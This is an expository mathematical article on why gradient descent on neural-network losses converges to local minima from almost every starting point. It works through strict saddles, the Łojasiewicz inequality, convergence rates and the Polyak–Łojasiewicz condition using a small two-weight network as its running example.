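# Why gradient descent on neural-network losses converges to local minima from almost every starting point

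## Gradient flow, critical points and the four conditions of the argument

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the network's outputs match a collection of examples. The loss function assigns a number to every possible choice of weights, and this number is smaller when the outputs match the examples better. Gradient descent, the method used in almost all training, starts from random weights and repeatedly moves them a short way in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.

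Gradient descent stops wherever the gradient of the loss is zero, and a network's loss has many such points that are not minima. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2017) point out in *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* that in many applications saddle points, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, far outnumber local minima. Gradient descent can converge to a saddle point from a badly chosen start, but it almost never does so from a random start if the loss meets certain conditions.

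The argument combines two results. In the 1960s, Stanisław Łojasiewicz proved an inequality which implies that, for a wide class of functions, a downhill path that stays in a bounded region converges to a single point. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, used the stable manifold theorem from dynamical systems theory to show that this point is almost never a saddle with downward curvature.

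### The loss as a function of the weights

Write θ for the list of all the weights and F(θ, x) for the network's output on input x. With m training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a function ℓ that scores one output against one target, the loss is

L(θ) = (1/m) · Σ ℓ(yᵢ, F(θ, xᵢ)).

The examples stay fixed during training, so L depends on θ alone. Gradient descent with step size η > 0 repeats the update

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

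where the gradient ∇L(θ) is the vector of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. Gradient flow is the limit of this procedure as η shrinks to zero: the weights move continuously, at the velocity

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

Along such a path the loss changes at the rate −‖∇L(θ)‖², so it falls until the gradient vanishes. Gradient descent is a crude numerical solution of the gradient flow equation that advances time by η at each step. In *Learning Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Bah, Rauhut and colleagues (2019) studied gradient flow first because its analysis involves no step sizes, although no one trains a network that way.

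### Critical points

A critical point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero. Gradient flow and gradient descent both stay at a critical point if they start there. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, helps distinguish one kind of critical point from another. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along its eigenvectors, so the loss curves upwards along an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue and downwards along one with a negative eigenvalue.

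At a local minimum, no nearby setting of the weights has a lower loss. A strict saddle is a critical point whose Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue. Lee and colleagues (2017) also count local maxima with negative curvature as strict saddles. The same proof covers both because it requires only one direction in which the loss curves downward.

The functions x⁴, x³ and −x⁴ all have zero slope and zero curvature at x = 0, yet only x⁴ has a minimum there. A non-strict saddle is a critical point, like those of x³ and −x⁴, that is not a local minimum even though its Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. Second derivatives cannot distinguish it from a minimum, and there is probably no efficient test that can do so for general functions of many variables. Even for polynomials of degree four, deciding whether a critical point with no negative Hessian eigenvalue is a local minimum is NP-hard,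 meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

### The two-weight network

The smallest network with a saddle has two weights. It multiplies its input by a, then multiplies the result by b, so its output is abx. Train it on the single example x = 1, y = 1 with the squared error and the loss is

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)².

The network is linear in x, but its loss is not convex in the weights. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) works through this example in full. The loss has slope b(ab − 1) in a and slope a(ab − 1) in b. Both slopes are zero exactly when ab = 1 or a = b = 0.

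The points with ab = 1 form a curve with two branches, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Each point has loss zero, so it is a global minimum, but none is isolated. The curvature along the curve is zero, and the curvature across it is a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, ½).

At the origin the loss is ½ and the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1. The loss curves up along (1, −1) and down along (1, 1). The origin is therefore a strict saddle, and it is the only critical point off the curve.

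Gradient flow in this network leaves the quantity a² − b² unchanged, and that is enough to predict where a path ends. Take the start (1, −0.5), where the loss is 1.125 and a² − b² = 0.75. At first b rises and a shrinks, to about 0.87 at the moment when b passes through zero; from then on both grow. With c for the conserved value, the end point has

a² = ½(c + √(c² + 4)) and b = 1/a,

which for c = 0.75 gives about (1.20, 0.83). Different starts thus lead to different minima, and the conserved quantity selects among them, a point that *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) makes for the same kind of network with an arbitrary target.

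*The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) treats gradient descent as a dynamical system in its own right and shows that each finite step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 1)². A step with a non-zero error therefore changes a² − b² unless that quantity is already zero. With η = 0.1, the first step from (1, −0.5) leads to (0.925, −0.35) and reduces a² − b² from 0.75 to 0.733. The run ends near (1.18, 0.85), another point on the same branch.

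Some starting points do lead to the saddle. From (1, −1), the two weights shrink together with opposite signs and approach (0, 0), where the loss is still ½. The same happens from every point on the line a = −b. But the flow escapes the saddle if the start is moved even slightly off this line. The flow from (1, −0.99) converges to about (1.005, 0.995), and the flow from (0.99, −1) converges to a point on the other branch, at about (−0.995, −1.005).

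The line a = −b has measure zero because it has length but no area. A start drawn from a continuous distribution over the plane, such as a Gaussian, therefore lands on it with probability zero. With more weights, a set has measure zero if it has no volume. "Almost every start" means all starts outside some set of measure zero. A start that isn't chosen at random can still fall inside that set. For example, setting both weights of the two-weight network to zero puts training exactly on the saddle, where it stays.

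### The four conditions

The general argument rests on four conditions.

1. The loss satisfies the Łojasiewicz inequality. Near every critical point θ\* there are a constant c > 0 and an exponent p, at least ½ and less than 1, such that ‖∇L(θ)‖ ≥ c · |L(θ) − L(θ\*)|^p.
2. The weights stay bounded: throughout training they remain within some finite distance of the origin.
3. Every critical point that is not a local minimum is a strict saddle.
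4. The update rule is non-singular: any set of measure zero is reachable in one update only from a set of measure zero.

If all four conditions hold, the weights converge to a local minimum from almost every starting point. Gradient descent, unlike gradient flow, also requires steps small enough that the loss keeps falling.

Conditions 1 and 2 together give convergence to a single critical point. A falling loss does not force the weights to stop anywhere, since they could circle forever along a winding valley, with the loss falling by less on each lap. The inequality rules this out by requiring the gradient's norm to be at least proportional to a power of the remaining drop in loss, which makes the total length of the path finite. Boundedness rules out weights that grow without limit. For example, the one-weight loss e^(−θ) has no critical point, and under gradient flow θ grows without limit,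 roughly as the logarithm of time.

Checking the inequality directly at every critical point of a real network is impractical, so proofs usually rely on Łojasiewicz's theorem that it holds for every real-analytic function, meaning one that equals its own power series near every point. Polynomials, the exponential and the sigmoid are real-analytic, and so are sums, products and compositions of such functions. A function can have derivatives of every order without being real-analytic. For example, the derivatives of e^(−1/x²), extended by the value 0 at x = 0, are all zero at 0, so its power series there is identically zero although the function is not. The activation function ReLU, max(0, z), is not real-analytic because it has a kink at z = 0. Bah and colleagues state that if the loss is real-analytic and the gradient flow path is bounded, the path converges to a critical point. When the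 loss is real-analytic, then, most of the work is proving that the path is bounded.

Nothing in this half of the argument favours minima. The path from (1, −1) to the origin satisfies conditions 1 and 2 perfectly well.

Conditions 3 and 4 rule out every end point except the local minima for almost every start. Near a strict saddle, the points from which the weights stay nearby forever lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the weight space, like the line a = −b in the plane, so they have measure zero. But training begins somewhere else, perhaps thousands of steps earlier. Condition 4 ensures that the initial weights from which training ever reaches those points also have measure zero.

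Gradient flow satisfies condition 4 automatically, because the flow can be smoothly reversed in time, and a smooth reversible motion cannot squeeze a region with volume into a set without any. Gradient descent with finite steps can violate the condition. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a one-weight loss that equals ½θ⁴ − 3θ² + 8 between −2 and 2 and θ² outside. At θ = 0 this loss has a local maximum with curvature −6, which is a strict saddle in the wider sense. With η = 0.5, every start beyond 2 in either direction lands exactly on 0 in one step and stays there. With η = 0.25, the first step only halves θ, so these starts no longer collapse to a single point. They also prove that for realistic networks, including those with ReLU activations and attention layers, the update is non-singular at almost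 all step sizes.

Condition 3 fails most easily, since one extra layer is enough to break it. With a third weight, the small network's loss becomes ½(xyz − 1)², and both the gradient and the Hessian are zero at the origin. The origin is still not a minimum, because along x = y = z = s the loss is ½(s³ − 1)², which decreases as s rises from zero. *Avoidance of Non-Strict Saddle Points by Blow-Up* (Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg, 2026) shows that almost every gradient-flow path avoids this saddle anyway, but the proof needs a different method.

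The argument needs both halves. Lee and colleagues' 2016 theorem shows that gradient descent converges to a strict saddle with probability zero, but as they remark, this is trivially true whenever the weights don't converge.

In the two-weight network, all four conditions hold under gradient flow. The loss is a polynomial, so it is real-analytic, and its squared gradient norm is 2(a² + b²)L, so the Łojasiewicz inequality holds with p = ½ at every minimum. The path from (1, −0.5) stays bounded because a² + b² never exceeds its final value of about 2.14. The only critical point that is not a minimum is a strict saddle, and the flow is reversible.

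### How low a local minimum lies

A local minimum is a point where no small change to the weights lowers the loss, but the loss there may still be large. The argument therefore does not show that gradient descent reaches a low loss. A local minimum that is not also a global minimum is usually called "spurious".

In some networks, including the two-weight network, every local minimum of the loss is global. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a less trivial case, in which a "student" network of two ReLU units learns to imitate a "teacher" network of the same form on Gaussian inputs. If the teacher's two weight vectors are at most 90 degrees apart, every critical point at which both student units have non-zero weights is either a global minimum or a strict saddle.

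Larger networks of the same type behave differently. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) simulated gradient flow from 10,000 random starts for a teacher with 17 ReLU units. When the student also had 17 units, 13.09% of the runs reached the global minimum, and most of the others stopped at spurious minima with a few distinct loss values. One extra student unit raised the share to 59.29%, and two raised it to 99.63%. In the paper's separate comparison of optimisers, plain gradient descent reached the global minimum in 13.25%, 64.18% and 77.50% of runs with zero, one and two extra units, so the benefit of the second extra unit is less certain than that of the first.

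Extra width does not always help either. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, constructed a teacher with three ReLU units and two inputs, and gave a computer-checked proof that a spurious minimum exists at every student width from three upwards. For teachers of this kind, they could remove the spurious minima whose output weights are non-negative by adding a trainable linear connection from input to output.

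## The Łojasiewicz inequality and why it brings the weights to a single point

Saying that a training run has "converged" can mean that its loss has levelled off, that its gradient has shrunk to zero, or that its weights have approached a fixed setting. Under gradient flow with bounded weights, the first two always happen. The weights can still keep moving forever, but the Łojasiewicz inequality rules this out.

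### What boundedness alone gives

Suppose the weights stay in a bounded region. The loss is continuous, so it cannot fall without limit there, and since it never rises it approaches some value L\*. The loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², so adding up the whole fall gives

∫ ‖∇L(θ(t))‖² dt = L(θ(0)) − L\*,

where the integral runs over all times from 0 to infinity. This total is finite. A quantity with a finite integral could still have tall, thin spikes at late times, but the gradient cannot spike in this way: the weights move at a bounded speed, and within a bounded region the gradient changes only gradually as they move. The gradient therefore tends to zero.

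The speed of the weights equals the norm of the gradient, so the weights slow down as well. But a point can slow down forever and still travel an unlimited distance. If its speed at time t is 1/t, the integral of the squared speed from t = 1 to infinity is 1, while the distance covered by time t is ln t, which has no upper limit. In a bounded region, such a point has to keep turning.

With a single weight this cannot happen, because a path that turned back would pass through the same point twice, and the loss falls whenever the weight moves. It cannot happen on a convex loss with at least one minimum either. *The convergence problem for dissipative autonomous systems* (Haraux and Jendoubi, 2015) shows that gradient flow on such a loss never increases its distance from any minimum, so once the path comes close to one, it stays close. A counterexample therefore needs at least two weights and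 a loss that is not convex.

### A bounded flow that circles for ever

The standard counterexample is the "Mexican hat" function in Absil, Mahony and Andrews (2005), *Convergence of the Iterates of Descent Methods for Analytic Cost Functions*. Gruen (2024), in *Non-sufficiency of smoothness in the gradient conjecture*, traces functions of this kind back to a 1944 paper by Haskell Curry on steepest descent and a 1982 textbook by Palis and de Melo. Haraux and Jendoubi give an explicit formula. In polar coordinates, with radius r and angle φ, it is

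L(r, φ) = e^(−1/(1−r²)) · [1 − (4r⁴/D) · sin(φ − 1/(1−r²))], where D = 4r⁴ + (1−r²)⁴,

inside the unit circle, and L = 0 on the circle and outside it. The loss is positive everywhere inside, so every point of the circle is a global minimum. The formula is infinitely differentiable except at the centre, and changing it near the centre to make it smooth there does not affect what happens near the circle.

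Consider the spiral φ = 1/(1−r²), which winds outwards towards the circle without reaching it. On the spiral the sine is 0 and the cosine is 1, and the gradient flow equations reduce to

dr/dt = 2r(1−r²)² · e^(−φ)/D and dφ/dt = 4r² · e^(−φ)/D.

Dividing one by the other gives dφ/dr = 2r/(1−r²)², which is the slope of the spiral, so a path that starts on the spiral stays on it. Its radius tends to 1 and its angle grows without limit, so the weights circle forever and repeatedly come arbitrarily close to every point of the unit circle.

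The loss on the spiral is exactly e^(−φ), so each lap multiplies it by e^(−2π), or about 0.0019. At r = 0.9 the loss is 0.0052, and one lap later, at r ≈ 0.956, it is about 0.00001. Near the circle the angle grows roughly as ln t, so each lap takes about 535 times as long as the one before. Training would therefore seem to have finished to anyone who monitored only the loss and the gradient.

The function has derivatives of every order but is not real-analytic, because it is zero on a whole region and a real-analytic function with that property is zero everywhere. Haraux and Jendoubi extend it to a family of functions whose spirals are φ = 1/(1−r²)^k for k = 1, 2, 3, .... They conjecture that, as k grows, these functions come arbitrarily close to being real-analytic, as measured by how fast their high-order derivatives grow. If they are right, no smoothness condition slightly weaker than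 analyticity would guarantee convergence.

### Isolated minima and curves of minima

This kind of circling also requires critical points that are not isolated. A limit point of the path is a point that the path comes arbitrarily close to at arbitrarily late times. A bounded path has at least one limit point, and every limit point is a critical point because the gradient tends to zero.

Suppose the critical points are isolated and a path has two limit points, A and B. Draw a sphere around A, small enough that B lies outside and A is the only critical point inside or on it. The path must pass from near A to near B and back infinitely often, crossing the sphere each time. Because the sphere is closed and bounded, these crossings accumulate at some point on it. That point is a limit point of the path and hence a critical point, which contradicts the choice of sphere. So the path has only one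 limit point and converges to it.

The same reasoning shows that the set of limit points is always connected, meaning it cannot be split into two separate pieces. When the critical points are isolated, a connected set of them is a single point, so the Łojasiewicz inequality isn't needed. This covers every Morse function, which is a smooth function whose Hessian is invertible at each critical point.

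Neural-network losses are rarely of this type. In the two-weight network the minima form the curve ab = 1, and connectedness alone would allow a path to drift back and forth along part of it. The conserved quantity a² − b² prevents this, because each curve a² − b² = c meets each branch of ab = 1 only once. But most networks do not have enough conserved quantities to determine the end point.

Luo, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks*, describe a slightly larger case. A network with two inputs, two hidden units with exponential activations, and six weights learns a target that a single such unit can produce. The network matches the target exactly if both units have the correct input weights and their output weights add up to the right total. These solutions form a line, because one output weight can be chosen freely. The network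 also matches the target if one unit reproduces it alone and the other has output weight zero and arbitrary input weights. These solutions form two planes, one for each choice of the unit that reproduces the target, and the line meets each plane in a point.

A loss whose minima form curves or surfaces can still behave simply if it curves upwards in every direction that leads off them. Mathematicians call this property Morse–Bott. The minima on the curve ab = 1 have it, because the loss's curvature across the curve is at least 2. For two-layer networks with enough training examples, Luo and colleagues divide the sets of perfect solutions into those that have the property almost everywhere and those that have it nowhere. An argument that covers networks in general must therefore work at minima that are neither isolated nor Morse–Bott.

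### The inequality

For a real-analytic loss, the inequality holds within some distance δ > 0 of each critical point θ\*:

‖∇L(θ)‖ ≥ c · |L(θ) − L(θ\*)|^p

with c > 0 and ½ ≤ p < 1. It limits how flat the loss can be at a point whose loss differs from that of θ\*. One immediate consequence is that all critical points within distance δ of θ\* have the same loss, since the left-hand side is zero at each of them.

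With one weight, the inequality follows from the loss's power series. If θ\* is at 0 and the loss is not constant, then L(θ) − L(0) = θ^k · g(θ) for some whole number k ≥ 2 and some function g with g(0) ≠ 0. Near 0, the size of the slope is close to k·|g(0)|·|θ|^(k−1), which is roughly proportional to |L(θ) − L(0)|^((k−1)/k), so p = 1 − 1/k. The quadratic ½θ² has p = ½ and θ⁴ has p = ¾. With several weights there is no single leading power, and Łojasiewicz's proof uses the geometry of sets defined by analytic equations and inequalities.

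The restriction p < 1 is essential. On the spiral of the Mexican hat, the ratio of the gradient norm to the loss tends to 1 as the path nears the circle. The inequality therefore holds there with p = 1 but fails for every smaller p, because L^p is much larger than L when L is small.

Łojasiewicz's proof that the inequality makes gradient-flow paths converge, *Sur les trajectoires du gradient d'une fonction analytique*, appeared in 1984 and is three pages long. His statement was about real-analytic functions, but *Resolution of singularities and geometric proofs of the Lojasiewicz inequalities* (2017) notes that the proof relies on the inequality alone. A loss that is not analytic but satisfies the inequality for some other reason is just as well behaved. (Which network losses qualify depends mainly on their activation functions.)

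### Why the path has finite length

A bounded path with limiting loss L\* has at least one limit point θ\*, and the loss there is L\*. If the loss ever reaches L\*, it stops falling, so the gradient is zero and the weights stop moving. Otherwise L(θ(t)) > L\* at all times, and (L − L\*)^(1−p) is positive and differentiable.

As long as the path is within distance δ of θ\*, the chain rule gives

d/dt (L − L\*)^(1−p) = (1−p) · (L − L\*)^(−p) · dL/dt = −(1−p) · (L − L\*)^(−p) · ‖∇L‖².

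The inequality implies that (L − L\*)^(−p) · ‖∇L‖ is at least c. Using this for one of the two factors of ‖∇L‖ leaves

d/dt (L − L\*)^(1−p) ≤ −c(1−p) · ‖∇L‖ = −c(1−p) · ‖dθ/dt‖.

The last factor is the speed of the weights, and the integral of the speed is the length of the path. Integrating from time 0, where the loss is L₀, to any later time gives

length of path ≤ (L₀ − L\*)^(1−p) / (c(1−p)).

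The right-hand side does not depend on the final time, so the path has finite total length. It must therefore converge, because the length remaining after time t tends to zero as t grows.

The inequality holds only within distance δ of θ\*, and the path might leave that ball. Criscitiello and Rebjock (2024) address this in *Gradient flows and the Łojasiewicz inequality, with an application to higher-order criticality*, using an argument from Absil and colleagues. The path comes arbitrarily close to θ\* while its loss approaches L\*, so at some time T the weights are within δ/2 of θ\* and the length bound computed from the loss at T is also below δ/2. After T, the path cannot travel the distance δ/2 that it would need to reach the edge of the ball, so it stays inside and the bound applies to the rest of the path. The part before T has finite length because it takes finite time.

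Starting the two-weight network at (1, −0.5) gives a numerical check of the bound on path length. The squared gradient norm is 2(a² + b²)L. Along this path a² + b² never drops below 0.75, its value when b passes through zero, so the inequality holds throughout with p = ½ and c = √1.5 ≈ 1.22. The loss falls from 1.125 to 0, so the bound on the path's length is √3 ≈ 1.73. The actual length is about 1.43, and the straight-line distance between the path's ends is 1.35.

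In 1998 Krzysztof Kurdyka replaced the power in this argument with a more general increasing function Ψ, where Ψ(0) = 0. His condition is Ψ′(L − L\*) · ‖∇L‖ ≥ 1, and the same calculation bounds the length of the path by Ψ(L₀ − L\*). Łojasiewicz's inequality is the case Ψ(s) = s^(1−p)/(c(1−p)). The one-weight loss e^(−1/θ²) is so flat at zero that no exponent below 1 works, but it satisfies Kurdyka's condition with Ψ(s) = 1/√(ln(1/s)), because Ψ(L(θ)) is then |θ|, whose slope has size 1. Kurdyka proved that such a Ψ exists for every differentiable function that is definable in an o-minimal structure, a class that logicians designed to exclude infinite oscillation. This class excludes the Mexican hat, whose groove winds round infinitely often.

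Haraux and Jendoubi prove a similar result for weights with momentum, which move like a ball with friction, θ″ + θ′ = −∇L(θ). If the loss is real-analytic and both position and velocity stay bounded, the weights again converge to one critical point. The loss can rise temporarily, so the proof uses the quantity ½‖θ′‖² + L + ε∇L·θ′, which never increases for a small ε > 0. On smooth losses that are not analytic, convergence can fail even with momentum. If M is the Mexican hat, the path that circles under gradient flow on M also solves the equation with friction for the loss M − ½‖∇M‖².

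### Minima that hold nearby paths

The length bound also implies that a path starting near a local minimum θ\* of a real-analytic loss stays near θ\*. At such a starting point, L₀ − L(θ\*) is small and positive, so the remaining path is short. In dynamical-systems terms, the minimum is stable.

Absil and Kurdyka (2006), in *On the stable equilibrium points of gradient systems*, prove that for real-analytic losses a critical point is stable under gradient flow exactly when it is a local minimum. Without analyticity, a stable critical point need not be a local minimum, and a local minimum can be unstable. For example, every point on the rim of the Mexican hat is a global minimum, yet a path that starts right beside one on the spiral travels all the way round the circle.

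For the other direction, consider the one-weight function sin(6π/x) · e^(−1/x²), set to 0 at x = 0, which Criscitiello and Rebjock use for a related purpose. It is negative at points arbitrarily close to 0, so 0 is not a local minimum. But it also has critical points arbitrarily close to 0 on both sides, and a path cannot cross them, so every path that starts near 0 stays near 0.

Criscitiello and Rebjock prove that if a critical point of a real-analytic loss is not a local minimum, at least one gradient-flow path leads away from it, even if the Hessian there has no negative eigenvalue. This does not show that a typical path leads away from it.

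### How fast the weights converge

Write z = L − L\* for the loss that remains to be lost. Since dz/dt = −‖∇L‖², the inequality gives

dz/dt ≤ −c² · z^(2p).

For p = ½ the right-hand side is −c²z, so z shrinks at least as fast as e^(−c²t). The distance from the weights to their limit is at most the length of the remaining path, which is at most 2√z/c, so this distance shrinks at least as fast as e^(−c²t/2).

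For p > ½, dividing by z^(2p) and integrating gives

z(t) ≤ ((2p−1)c²t)^(−1/(2p−1)).

Substituting this into the length bound shows that the distance to the limit is at most of order t^(−(1−p)/(2p−1)). An exponent p below ½ would bring the weights to a critical point in finite time. That is impossible when the gradient varies smoothly, because the same path run backwards would start at a critical point and leave it, whereas a path that starts at a critical point stays there.

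Conventions for the exponent differ. Haraux and Jendoubi call 1 − p the exponent, so their larger exponents mean faster convergence. *Approximation of solutions of parameter-dependent problems by residual neural networks* (Carpio, 2026) states the rates with the power on the same side as here. If the inequality holds for one value of p, it also holds for every larger value below 1 in a small enough neighbourhood, so the smallest valid p is the most informative.

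The loss x⁴ tests the formula. Its slope has size 4|x|³ = 4L^(3/4), so p = ¾ and c = 4. The predicted distance is of order t^(−1/2) and the predicted loss of order t^(−2). Gradient flow solves dx/dt = −4x³, and from x = 1 the exact solution is

x(t) = 1/√(1 + 8t),

which agrees with both predictions. At t = 100 the weight is still 0.035 away from the minimum, and at t = 10,000 it is 0.0035 away. On the quadratic ½x², the distance at t = 100 is already e^(−100), about 10^(−43). The length bound for x⁴ from x = 1 comes to exactly 1, the true length of the path, so in general the bound cannot be improved. Higher powers are slower still. For x¹⁰ the distance shrinks as t^(−1/8), and reducing it tenfold takes 100 million times as long.

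Networks can also have end points that gradient descent approaches slowly. If the two-weight network has target 0 instead of 1, its loss is ½(ab)², and the minima are the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin. The gradient norm is |ab|·√(a² + b²), and since a² + b² is at least 2|ab|, the inequality at the origin holds with p = ¾. No smaller exponent works, because on the line a = b the loss is ½a⁴ and the gradient norm is √2|a|³.

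From the start (1, 1), both weights equal 1/√(1 + 2t) and are still about 0.07 at t = 100. The path from (1, 0.9) conserves a² − b² = 0.19 and converges to (0.436, 0), where the loss has positive curvature in b and p = ½. By t = 100 it is within 10^(−8) of that point. Only starts with |a| = |b| converge to the origin, and they have measure zero. But a path that starts near these lines converges to a point near the origin, where the curvature across the axis is small, so its convergence is exponential but slow. From (1, 0.99), the guaranteed decay factor is only about e^(−0.02t).

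In networks generally, p = ½ holds at a minimum if the loss is Morse–Bott there. Near such a minimum, the loss exceeds its minimum value by an amount comparable to the squared distance from the surface of minima, and the gradient norm is comparable to the distance itself. Quentin Rebjock and Nicolas Boumal proved in 2024 that, for twice continuously differentiable losses, p = ½ also implies that the loss is Morse–Bott. Luo and colleagues find sets of solutions where the loss is nowhere Morse–Bott. At these solutions p is therefore greater than ½, and the inequality no longer guarantees exponential convergence.

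Carpio uses the convergence theorem to justify training by solving the gradient flow equation with an ordinary differential equation solver. In one test, a small residual network with sigmoid activations learned the solutions of a spring equation from 441 examples in about five minutes on a laptop. However, her theorem for networks is too strong, because it states that gradient flow converges to a critical point whenever the activations are analytic, and that this point gives the optimal weights.

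Convergence requires the weights to stay bounded, which the theorem does not guarantee. For example, a single sigmoid unit with one weight θ, input 1 and target 1 has the loss (1 − 1/(1 + e^(−θ)))². This loss has no critical point, so gradient descent increases the weight without limit. Even when the weights do converge, the limit need not be a minimum. In the two-weight network, gradient descent from (1, −1) converges to the saddle.

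The inequality also constrains the direction from which the weights approach their limit. René Thom conjectured that, for a convergent gradient-flow path of a real-analytic function, the line from the limit to the moving point settles into a fixed direction, so the path does not spiral around its limit. Kurdyka, Mostowski and Parusiński prove this in *Proof of the gradient conjecture of R. Thom*, using a modified version of the length argument because finite length alone does not guarantee a limiting direction.

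Gruen constructs a smooth function with a gradient path that converges with finite length while its angle, which follows ln ln(1/r), grows without bound. The printed formula has an error in a derivative, but the construction works if the factor in front of the sine is ℓ/(r(1 + ℓ²)), where ℓ = ln(1/r). The path spirals so slowly that, starting from radius ½, it completes its first full turn at a radius of about 10^(−161).

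### Bounds on the exponent

Łojasiewicz's theorem guarantees that some p below 1 exists without giving its value. For polynomials there is an explicit bound. Didier D'Acunto and Kurdyka proved in 2005 that a polynomial of degree d in n variables satisfies the inequality at each of its critical points with

p ≤ 1 − 1/(d(3d−3)^(n−1)).

This bound applies directly to linear networks with squared error, whose losses are polynomials in the weights. For the two-weight network, d = 4 and n = 2, so the bound is 35/36, while the true exponent at its minima is ½. The bound guarantees only that the distance to the limit shrinks as t^(−1/34). At that rate, reducing the distance tenfold multiplies the time needed by 10³⁴. With ten weights and the same degree, the guaranteed rate is t^(−p) with p below one billionth. With a million weights, the denominator in the bound has more than 954,000 digits.

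A better proof could not remove this growth for polynomials in general. Consider

f(x) = x₁² + (x₁ − x₂²)² + (x₂ − x₃²)² + … + (xₙ₋₁ − xₙ²)²,

a polynomial of degree four whose only zero is the origin. Every flow path that starts close enough to the origin ends there, so the length bound implies that the distance from the origin is at most a constant times f^(1−p). Now choose a small number s and set xₙ = s, xₙ₋₁ = s², xₙ₋₂ = s⁴ and so on. Every term except x₁² vanishes, and f equals s raised to the power 2ⁿ. The distance from the origin is at least s. Both facts can hold for all small s only if 2ⁿ(1−p) ≤ 1, which means p ≥ 1 − 1/2ⁿ. With ten variables p is already above 0.999.

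The polynomial f is an artificial worst case, and a particular network can have a much smaller exponent, as the two-weight network does. Finding a network's exponent requires analyzing its critical points. Carpio quotes a formula that determines the exponent at an isolated zero from the curves along which the gradient is parallel to a coordinate axis. The formula doesn't identify which of these curves gives the exponent, and it doesn't apply where the minima form curves.

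### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

Work on training often uses a stronger condition with a similar name, which Boris Polyak introduced in 1963. A loss with global minimum value L_min satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition on a region if there is a constant μ > 0 such that

‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ · (L(θ) − L_min)

everywhere in the region. A gradient-flow path that stays in the region then loses its excess loss at least as fast as e^(−2μt). The condition resembles Łojasiewicz's inequality with p = ½, but it compares the loss with the global minimum, whereas Łojasiewicz's inequality compares it with the loss at a nearby critical point. A region where PL holds therefore contains no critical points except global minima.

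In the two-weight network with target 1, L_min = 0 and ‖∇L‖² = 2(a² + b²)L, so PL holds with constant μ on any region where a² + b² stays above μ > 0. Near the curve ab = 1, any μ slightly below 2 works. At the origin the gradient is zero but the loss is ½, so PL fails for every μ > 0.

Near the origin, the gradient norm is close to √(a² + b²), which is at least √(2|ab|), and the loss differs from ½ by about |ab|. Łojasiewicz's inequality therefore holds there with p = ½ and, for instance, c = 1, which is why the path from (1, −1) approaches the saddle exponentially fast.

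PL can fail at global minima too. With target 0, the origin is a global minimum of the two-weight network's loss, but a² + b² falls to zero there, so no positive μ works throughout any neighbourhood of the origin.

| Critical point of the two-weight network | Loss there | Smallest Łojasiewicz exponent | PL condition nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), target 1 | 0 | ½ | holds |
| Origin, target 1 | ½ | ½ | fails |
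| Origin, target 0 | 0 | ¾ | fails |

A path can satisfy PL along its whole length even if the condition fails elsewhere. The flow conserves a² − b², so a² + b² never falls below |a² − b²| along a path. From (1, −0.5) with target 1, this gives μ = 0.75, and the loss falls at least as fast as 1.125 · e^(−1.5t). From (1, −0.99), which is much closer to the line a = −b that leads into the saddle, μ is only 0.0199. This μ goes to zero as the start approaches the line, and on the line itself only Łojasiewicz's inequality still applies.

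## Which network losses satisfy the inequality

Łojasiewicz's theorem covers every real-analytic loss, and the loss is almost always real-analytic when a finite network with smooth activations is trained on a finite dataset. ReLU networks need a more general form of the inequality. If the width or depth is infinite, the inequality can fail even for analytic losses.

### Analytic activations

A network applies a finite chain of operations to its weights. Sums, products, compositions and quotients with non-zero denominators all preserve analyticity, so the loss is analytic if each component is.

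| Component | Real-analytic? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix products, convolutions, skip connections | yes | polynomials in the weights |
| tanh, sigmoid | yes | ratios of exponentials with positive denominators |
| Softplus, ln(1 + e^z) | yes | logarithm of a number above 1 |
| GELU, z·Φ(z), where Φ is the normal distribution function | yes | Φ is the integral of an analytic function |
| Softmax, e^(zⱼ)/Σₖe^(zₖ) | yes | the denominator is positive |
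| Layer normalisation, (z − mean)/√(variance + ε) | if ε > 0 | with ε = 0 the formula divides by zero when all entries are equal |
| ReLU, max-pooling | no | kinks |
| Rounding to a few bits | no | jumps |

The loss function is applied last, and both squared error and cross-entropy are analytic in the network's outputs. Squared error is a polynomial. Cross-entropy for correct class k is ln(Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)) − zₖ, where the zⱼ are the outputs, and the logarithm is analytic because the sum is positive. Averaging over finitely many examples preserves analyticity.

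Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) use this route in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* to prove that transformer language models are real-analytic in their weights if the activation is analytic and ε > 0. The causal mask, which stops a token from attending to later ones, preserves analyticity because a fixed mask only leaves some terms out of the softmax (*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, 2026). GELU, z·Φ(z), is analytic because it equals its power series everywhere, although Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar list it among the activations that are only piecewise analytic.

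Putting a tanh between the two weights of the running example gives the loss ½(b·tanh(a) − 1)². This loss isn't a polynomial, so the explicit bound on the exponent no longer applies, but the inequality still holds at every critical point. The squared gradient norm is 2L·(tanh²(a) + b²/cosh⁴(a)), and the factor in parentheses is positive at every minimum, so p = ½ there.

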